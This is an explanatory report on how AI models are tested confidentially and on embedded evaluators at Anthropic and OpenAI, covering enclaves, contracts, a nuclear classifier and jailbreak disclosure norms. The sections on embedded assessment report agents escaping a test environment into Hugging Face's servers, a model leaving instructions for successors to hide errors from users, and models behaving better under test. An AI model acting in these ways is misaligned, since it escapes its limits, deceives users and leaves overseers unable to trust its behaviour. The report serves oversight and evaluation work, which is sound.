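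Enclaves that include a GPU have removed most of this penalty. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared runs with and without protection on the same machine and found that protection slowed a well-configured system by about 1% to 3%. The slowdown could reach 30% to 40% with standard settings, and was 10% to 13% for training. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they assumed the enclave was secure. Their comparison is still much better evidence about speed than an estimate from two different machines.

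Model size is a harder limit. The H100 GPU in the Google pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of them just to store its parameters. Trask and colleagues say their next step is clusters of many machines, but the 2024 team warned that the timing of traffic between machines in a cluster might leak details of the model. Development is also expensive. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a recommended grant of $10,943,400 over two years from Open Philanthropy for this work.

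Other fields, such as medicine, may share the cost of developing confidential testing. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that hospitals can now have medical AI tested on patient data in an enclave without exposing the data or the model's code.

### Proving that a stated test ran on a stated model

A regulator or customer who didn't see the test may doubt that the published score belongs to the model on sale. Schnabl and colleagues designed their enclave to address this doubt. It computes fingerprints of the weights, the test code and the test questions, and the chip signs a statement that ties them to the score. The statement goes into a public log. A second enclave can later run the model for customers, starting only if the weights match the fingerprint. Anyone can then check that this model got this score on this test without seeing the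 weights or the questions, though they can't check whether the questions were any good. Further training changes the fingerprint, so a developer that updates its model weekly would need a new statement each week.

A zero-knowledge proof does a similar job with mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The developer publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the weights without revealing them, then runs the test and produces a proof that the committed weights give the claimed score. The verifier can check the proof but learns nothing else about the weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the model's architecture and the test sequences are public, so the proof keeps the developer's weights secret but not the tester's data.

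A valid proof can also show less than it appears to. In the setting that *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) examines, the verifier accepts a proof as long as some set of weights matches the commitment and produces the output. A provider could therefore commit to weights that make a large model do only trivial work. A proof about one set of weights also doesn't show that customers get the same set. Schnabl and colleagues describe one zero-knowledge method as orders of magnitude slower than theirs, so for now zero-knowledge proofs are a poor choice for testing large models.

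| Method | What it hides | What it does not protect against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled interface | The weights, from the tester | A developer that reads or stores the prompts; reconstruction from detailed outputs | Building and watching the interface |
| Supervised room | Documents and internals, from everyone outside | Memory; a developer that watches the test | Staff time |
| Secure enclave | The weights, from the tester; the prompts, from the developer | Broken chips; code that nobody reviewed; a bad test | Legal work and code review |
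| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights, from the verifier | A developer that sees the test; a different model on sale | Computing |

### How nuclear officials helped build a filter without sharing secrets

All of these methods work only if the tester can put the secret into a prompt or a program. Officials with classified knowledge of nuclear weapons can't do that, even to help a company recognise dangerous conversations. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, found a way around this.

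In April 2024, NNSA staff began a year of red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They used what they learned to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was written at a classification level that allowed NNSA to share it with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier that screens for signs of weapons development.

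Testing the classifier raised a second problem, because Anthropic would not show the NNSA its users' conversations and the NNSA could not supply classified material. So Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores agreed with the expected labels. Anthropic revised the classifier in response, and the two repeated the cycle.

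In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. If the only errors were the 5.2% of worrying prompts that it missed, and these made up 3.8% of all prompts, then about 73% of the prompts were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported more than 300 prompts in total. If there were exactly 300, about 219 would have been worrying and 81 harmless.

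The classifier flagged none of the 81 harmless prompts, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 81. Even a much lower rate would matter, because almost nobody who discusses nuclear physics is building a bomb. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in a thousand is dangerous and that the classifier flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged conversations would be dangerous.

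The classifier did produce false alarms in real use. Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic, and when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were trying dangerous prompts and didn't know it was running. That is a good sign, though Anthropic has not published error rates for real traffic.

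It is unclear whether Anthropic used the artificial prompts only to test the classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic also trained the classifier on them. Anthropic's own account mentions only testing, but it also describes revising the classifier after each round. Unless the last round used new prompts, the 94.8% measures performance on examples that the builders had already tuned the classifier to.

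### Passing on a usable product in place of the secret

The nuclear case suggests a method for handling other secrets. The people who hold the secret work out what the recipient needs to do, then supply something that makes it possible. Anthropic needed to recognise dangerous conversations, which takes far less knowledge than explaining why they are dangerous. The recipient builds a tool from what it has been given and writes its own test cases, and the secret's holders grade the results.

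Testers and developers can share something much smaller than a classifier. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wanted to know whether its findings on an OpenAI model conflicted with the company's internal results. According to Charnock, OpenAI attested that they did not, without handing over those results. A cleared specialist could likewise rate a chatbot's answer "severe" or "harmless" without giving reasons.

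Each mark the specialist gives still reveals a little of the secret about where they draw the line, and a recipient who submits thousands of carefully varied prompts could work out most of that boundary. The holder should therefore limit the number of rounds, just as a red team limits how often engineers can query a withheld test set. The finished tool also needs protection, because an attacker who could see its scores would learn which wordings pass.

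The recipient has to trust much of what the holder provides without being able to check it. If the NNSA had made its indicators too narrow, Anthropic's tests might not have revealed the problem, since the NNSA supplied both the indicators and the test examples. A second group of cleared experts could write separate test prompts, which would catch some of these mistakes without revealing the secret to more people.

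### What contracts should cover

Contracts restrict what testers disclose, publish and keep. OpenAI requires its outside assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Their payment never depends on the results. OpenAI has published excerpts from these contracts, which is unusual and helpful.

The excerpts give OpenAI a lot of control. Under them, OpenAI's confidential information includes the contract's terms, the assessor's own work product, and the outputs of any model or version that OpenAI hasn't released by the time the assessor wants to publish. For findings about the finished product, the restriction on outputs ends when the product is released. But some of the most revealing tests use early checkpoints or versions without refusals, which are never released to the public, so findings about them always need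 OpenAI's written permission.

In another excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. Assessors may disclose what a law or a court requires, but they must first try to limit the disclosure and give OpenAI the chance to take part in the proceedings. A voluntary warning to a regulator doesn't clearly fit that exception. When a contract leaves people unsure what they can report, they may stay silent, as did the contractors who told Singh and colleagues that they had kept a safety issue from their own client. A short clause could remove the doubt by naming the people inside the company, and any authorities outside it, that testers may always report to.

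The parties also have to agree on how long to keep the evidence. Destroying it early reduces the harm from a leak, but then nobody can settle a dispute about a finding or repeat the test. A contract can set different periods for different material. The parties could delete the model's dangerous answers as soon as whoever found the flaw has retested the fix, while the tester keeps the attacks it withheld and both sides keep a record of what they ran.

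Records of test runs became more important after faulty test environments let models reach real systems in the summer of 2026, as a later section describes. In a commentary for SC Media, a security specialist proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run. It would include the version of the test environment, its actual network access, the list of targets, the settings of the model and its safeguards, and whether other clients shared the environment. Evaluators could keep this record without keeping the prompts.

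The commentary adds two duties. An evaluator that discovers a serious fault would have to tell every client whose tests used the faulty setup, even if the fault was found during another client's test. If a client asked, the evaluator would also have to check that client's old runs for the fault and report the result. Ordinary contracts often require notice only when something goes wrong in the client's own engagement, so a client could rely for months on results from a faulty test.

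This is one writer's proposal, and nobody has yet shown how well it works. The records would be easy to keep but very hard to reconstruct after logs have expired and the people who ran the test have left. For tests in an enclave, part of the record already exists, because the signed fingerprints identify the software that ran. If someone later finds a fault in that software, the evaluator can tell which clients to contact without reading any prompts.

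## What happens when outside evaluators work inside a company?

An embedded assessor is an external tester who works inside the developer's premises or systems under agreed rules of access. Controlled interfaces and enclaves let outsiders test a model without copying it, but they reveal almost nothing about how the company itself uses the model or how its staff respond when a monitor raises an alarm. An embedded assessor can learn both if the company allows it. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave embedded assessors access in 2026, on very different terms.

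### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against this. Staff may have been using the model internally long before then, and a misaligned model could do damage in that time, for instance by poisoning its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

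The argument became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo points out that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An embedded assessor could have caught it only by watching that particular test while it ran.

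A company can also share its secrets more safely with embedded evaluators, because it can show them documents that it would never send outside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, makes this point and recommends starting with three subjects: how developers monitor their internal agents, what permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators had already made shorter visits. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents.

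### What the companies promised in September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to advance models more slowly and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged that his company would do the same. Both promised evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. These included time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

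The phrase "employee-like access" is vague, because a payroll clerk and an engineer on the training team are both employees but have different access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

At the end of September, both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to accept independent assessments of their safety controls. The accord commits them to less than Altman had promised, because a company could satisfy it with an assessor who sees far less than an employee does.

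### What Anthropic has put in place

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. METR can check this promise of access much more easily because Anthropic named a group of employees for comparison. If METR can't open a file, it can ask whether the risk teams can.

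Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six METR researchers also work separately from their METR colleagues, who can't see their material even if they work with Anthropic on something else.

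METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that they agreed on in advance. If METR considers a redaction excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. In ordinary external tests, by contrast, OpenAI reviews and approves what testers publish.

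These terms followed difficult negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The same information can be valuable to a competitor and essential for judging a risk. One example might be a description of how a company rewards its models during training. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

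Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those at the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is the only evaluator at the highest tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

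Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic chose METR and entered the arrangement voluntarily, while banks don't choose their examiners. Anthropic does require evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations, which removes some obvious reasons to be lenient.

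### The summer pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI had piloted an embedded review before Altman's promise. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, also from Reuters, describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the premises.

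METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators found flaws that OpenAI says it has since fixed in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so the findings would still be open in the handover record described earlier.

The public learned rather little from the pilot. Unlike evaluators in some earlier work, METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions independently, so readers could not reliably tell whether the summary was complete. The summary appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended, and covered the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review. The pilot is good evidence that two outsiders can find new faults in three weeks, but much weaker evidence of how well the monitoring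 works now. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

Evaluators had even less time in a separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit initially had two days on site, and six in total after being invited back twice. More access would not have solved their problem, because they already had more material than they could read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers.

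### OpenAI's protocols of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced four embedded assessors. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols under six headings, and the assessors' own terms show how the protocols work in practice.

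Under the first heading, scoping and iteration, the two sides agree on the scope of an engagement before it begins, along with the access, resources and safety arrangements it needs. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The concern is practical, since UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors from users.

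Assessors working inside a company can change their plan once they see what is there. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can request more access as they go, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason to consider refusals carefully.

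The next arrangement is a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, where OpenAI provides Transluce with devices, workspace and computing power. OpenAI must also approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce may use some of its own tests on the models, but it should assume that OpenAI may see them because OpenAI owns the machines.

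Transluce takes oversight issues and disputes first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so at least one body besides the company's management can see what the public version leaves out. But the committee is part of OpenAI's structure, not an outside regulator.

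Discussions with employees have stricter rules. Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI attests to it, which here means confirming it in a formal statement and is unrelated to enclaves. The rule is reasonable because an engineer may be mistaken or may only be repeating what a colleague said. But it also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm a remark that embarrasses it.

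The protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, the waiting times between one role and another. The Straits Times notes that AI companies worry about embedded staff taking proprietary information to rivals. An assessor who hopes to work for OpenAI may also hesitate to criticise it. Payment can have a similar effect, and Transluce is accepting none for this pilot apart from the computing, equipment and workspace. The newsletter thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a conflict disclosure should still tell readers of Goodfire's findings about the offer.

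The last heading covers publication and responsible disclosure periods, which give a developer time to repair a flaw before the public learns about it. Transluce has to show OpenAI its report before release, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise has editorial control, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, including at least one that Transluce will work with. This exception is serious because the main argument for embedding was that models can do harm inside a company before anyone releases them.

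### How the four engagements differ

The terms below come from announcements by Apollo Research (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), Transluce and OpenAI, supplemented by press reports that quote them. "General terms" are those OpenAI has described for its assessors as a group.

| Assessor | Duration | Access | Contact with staff | Publication rights | Redaction rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
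| Apollo Research | Four months, with a team of six | Relevant code, data, training results and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions; employees' statements need attestation or independent proof | OpenAI may request removal of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
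| METR | First phase covers one training run | Samples of that run's checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records | General terms: discussions with responsible staff, depending on what the evaluation needs | General terms: can publish its findings | General terms: OpenAI redacts confidential information first |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December; about eight more intended in early 2027 | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Researchers who can provide context | Editorial control, but no results about internal-only models | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information; Transluce can say whether this meaningfully affected its conclusions |
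| Goodfire | Continuing collaboration | The internals of models during training runs | Works with OpenAI's researchers, who are its main audience | Will publish findings as the work progresses | General terms: OpenAI redacts confidential information first |

Of the four firms, Goodfire has the role least like an auditor's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI calling its own researchers the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work. This may be the fastest way to turn a finding into a better model, because the people who can fix the problem hear about it first. But it makes Goodfire more like a consultant, and the public should rely on the other three firms for an outside check.

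### Does a right to explain redactions protect the reader?

Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can describe how this affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. If OpenAI declines an attestation, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off during part of a training run. Apollo can't find the gap in the records it has, and OpenAI refuses to attest to it. Apollo could write that OpenAI declined to attest to a claim about monitoring, and that it therefore can't conclude that the monitor covered the whole run. The reader learns that something is missing and roughly where, but not whether the monitor was off for ten minutes or two weeks.

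The more often OpenAI refuses for harmless reasons, the less a refusal should worry the reader. Suppose the reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the gap was two weeks and a 90% chance that it was ten minutes. If OpenAI would refuse 80% of the time after a two-week gap and 20% of the time after a ten-minute one, a refusal raises the chance of a two-week gap to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If OpenAI would refuse only 2% of the time after a ten-minute gap, the chance rises to about 82%. If it would refuse 80% of the time in both cases, the chance stays at 10%.

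The right therefore protects readers best when refusals are rare. Apollo could help by reporting how many attestations it requested and received. One refusal in forty requests would suggest that something unusual had happened, while thirty would suggest that the company refuses routinely.

If evidence is redacted, Apollo can still publish its conclusion, but readers have to trust Apollo because they cannot check the evidence themselves. OpenAI has agreed not to seek redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. This helps, but an unfavourable finding can easily contain confidential details too, and both sides might then disagree in good faith about why OpenAI wants a sentence removed. These terms are still a clear improvement on the summer pilot, where the evaluators could not disclose redactions independently.

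### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access in its own pilot is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, includes wider criticism from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

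Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read Slack, the company's internal messaging service. This matters because an assessor can only request a document if they have some idea that it exists. An engineer may message a colleague about a problem months before anyone writes a report on it, if anyone ever does. Full access would expose a lot of private and irrelevant conversation, but OpenAI could give assessors access to only the channels where staff discuss training runs and safety incidents.

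OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things assessors learn informally. It said no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurances, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

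The lack of standards is a weak defence, because Altman had set one himself and Anthropic came much closer to meeting it a month earlier. Evaluators have also begun to write their own, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which Transluce will follow in describing its working conditions. OpenAI's promise to deepen access is more persuasive in Transluce's case, because the two already plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

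Critics also think the assessments cover too little. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR had asked for a broad survey of misalignment, and had said that independent researchers should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to let METR assess its monitors more broadly, but they have not settled the scope. Within the one training run, METR can set its own priorities and revise its searches as it learns more, so its assessment could be thorough, though narrow.

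thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The comparison with GovAI's recommendations is also unflattering. The assessments deal with alignment in some depth, but none of them centres on the permissions and security controls of internal agents, and pilots of six weeks or four months are not continuous. On the other hand, a small team with a precise question is more likely to finish than one that has to judge the whole company, as the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests.

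Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies. The objection about control is still sound, because Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo may be unable to check the reason for withholding something it has never seen.

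### The dismissal of three researchers

Assessors also depend on employees being willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made employees less willing. On 1 October, the company confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that, according to the company, the violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety.

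Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three fired researchers said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

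OpenAI rejected their account. Its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, says an investigation found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It also says that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that the company forgives good-faith mistakes. But the company gave no more specific reasons, as Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't tell which side is right.

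The researchers also claimed that what OpenAI said about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely about safety. No one has measured this effect, and the researchers have a grievance, but the claim is plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals. Employees who know that three colleagues lost their jobs over sharing information, but not what they shared, have to guess what is allowed, and the safest choice is to tell assessors as little as possible.

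Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did include METR among its four assessors in November, though with a narrower assignment than METR wanted. A written rule could do more to reassure the remaining staff. It would list what employees may tell an assessor without asking, and what they must clear first and with whom. It would also include a promise that nobody will lose their job for a disclosure that follows the list.

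## Which findings should be published, when and by whom?

Red teams should usually publish how often a model failed, how serious the failures were and how long the repairs took. They should usually withhold working attacks until developers have dealt with them, and permanently withhold any dangerous knowledge in the model's answers. Several published proposals point towards this division, but people disagree about how long the delay should last and who should decide when it ends.

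### Whom does secrecy protect?

Publication helps most when several products share a flaw. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) notes that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar ones, so a developer that keeps a finding to itself may leave other companies' users exposed. Publication also lets outsiders check a developer's claims, gives researchers real attacks to study, and lets customers see whether anyone tested for the harms that matter in their business.

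Attackers can read published reports too. Published attacks also get into training data and spoil later tests, as Anthropic found with a chicken company it had invented for a test.

Developers also worry that a shocking example could make headlines, that a written record could turn up in court, and that governments could react. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. According to the same article, an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

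| Reason to withhold | Whom it mainly protects | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| The attack works on a live product | Users and the public | When every affected product has a fix |
| The model's answer contains dangerous knowledge | The public | Perhaps never |
| Publication would spoil a test | Everyone who relies on the score | When the red team retires the test |
| A transcript contains personal data | The person concerned | When someone removes the data |
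| The report reveals trade secrets | The developer | When competitors know them anyway |
| The finding is embarrassing | The developer | At no definite point |
| The finding could support a lawsuit | The developer | When the legal risk has passed |

One way to tell whether a developer is withholding a report because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing is to imagine the report without the company's name. Most of the embarrassment would disappear, but a working attack would still be dangerous because readers could try it on every popular model. Another way is to ask the developer what would have to happen before it agreed to publish. "When the other two companies have patched it" is an answer that someone can check later.

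The developer's own interests still deserve some weight in deciding what to publish. If every honest report brings bad press, companies may test less or write less down, which would hurt the public as well. Ganguli and colleagues observed in 2022 that most organisations that red-team their systems have strong incentives not to share the results.

### Anthropic's 2022 decision to release its attacks

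Anthropic published the attacks from its crowdworker experiment anyway, and the paper's appendix lists the arguments on both sides.

Ganguli and colleagues hoped that releasing their data would strengthen a norm of openness, so that people would learn about AI failures faster. Others could also use the data to build filters and automated attackers. An earlier public dataset of about 5,000 conversations had proved useful, and this one was much larger. Few others could afford to collect the same material, since crowdworkers had cost at least $60,000 and engineering and computing brought the total to at least $600,000.

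Anthropic's researchers noted that if they released the data, anyone could use it to train a harmful model. An independent researcher had just trained one, GPT-4chan, on posts from a notoriously toxic message board. The attacks might also expose unknown weaknesses in products already in use. Readers might find the transcripts upsetting, or pick out the worst ones to generate bad publicity. Personal data was another concern, since one group of 916 attacks had tried to extract it. Anthropic searched for patterns such as phone numbers and removed every match, although some of the addresses the model had produced were fictitious.

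Of these objections, only the fear of bad publicity was mainly about protecting Anthropic. Before deciding whether to release the data, the company reviewed a sample and consulted academics and representatives of three companies that deployed language models. They generally favoured release. Ganguli and colleagues still felt they had made the decision "in a vacuum", and they called for a neutral forum and shared norms for red-teaming and releasing the findings.

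The decision looks sensible for that dataset but is a weak precedent for more dangerous ones. Anthropic did not know whether its crowdworkers could judge an answer about bombs or drugs, and the models were far less capable than today's. Ganguli and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as better models produced more harmful results.

Anthropic now has much stricter disclosure rules for some findings. Its bounty programme pays outsiders for jailbreaks that elicit knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it forbids them to disclose any jailbreak without consent, "even resolved ones". The higher stakes justify keeping such a jailbreak secret, but they are a much weaker reason for hiding that one was found.

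### What developers disclose about their tests

The 2024 review of six red-teaming exercises by Feffer and colleagues found that all six uncovered risky behaviour and none led to a decision against release. The gaps in what organisers disclosed extended beyond the attacks. When the model was publicly available, they often left out the details of their repairs, which made it hard to tell whether they had done enough. They usually disclosed how much they had paid crowdworkers but not experts.

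Feffer and colleagues consider cost figures fairly safe to publish. They also want reports to list the important risks that nobody tested, so that readers don't assume the system passed tests that were never run. That list would help attackers a little by showing them where to start, but customers need it more.

Developers now put some of this information in the system cards for new models. OpenAI summarizes outside evaluations in its cards. The 2025 cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 describe an exercise in which specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a version that never refused, then scored how much it would help a novice. OpenAI also asked outsiders to review its method of estimating the worst possible misuse of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released. It recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

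Cards sometimes contain awkward admissions too, such as Anthropic's report of contaminated training data in its card for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 also covers restrictions on access. But a developer chooses what goes into its own card, and a summary gives readers little evidence to check its conclusion against. Some outside testers publish fuller reports.

There is also some evidence that the tests behind the cards are uneven. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026. A C+ means that a company's tests vary in validity and have little external input. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, a D−.

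### Why coordinated disclosure fits AI imperfectly

Computer security researchers settled a similar argument with coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately and publish it after a fix or an agreed delay. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken in reports, helped the affected companies agree on fixes and then published advisories. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the confidentiality period is usually 90 days. The deadline gives the company time to fix the flaw and stops it from delaying indefinitely.

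Publication deadlines are harder to set for AI because one attack may work on many companies' models. Suppose five developers share a flaw, and each has an 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days, independently of the others. The chance that all five fix it in time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Publishing on day 90 would therefore usually expose the users of at least one company, but waiting for the slowest company would remove the pressure that makes a deadline useful.

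An AI flaw may also have no complete fix. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both can be right because a filter may stop one way of disguising a request within a day and still fail against an attacker who adapts. An embargo that lasts "until the fix" could therefore last indefinitely. A fixed end date works better, perhaps with a shorter embargo if the attack's success rate falls below an agreed level.

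Later training can undo even a good fix. An attack that was harmless when the red team published it would then work again, and the instructions would already be online. The developer should therefore include every published attack in its regression tests.

These difficulties do not yet matter for many companies. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

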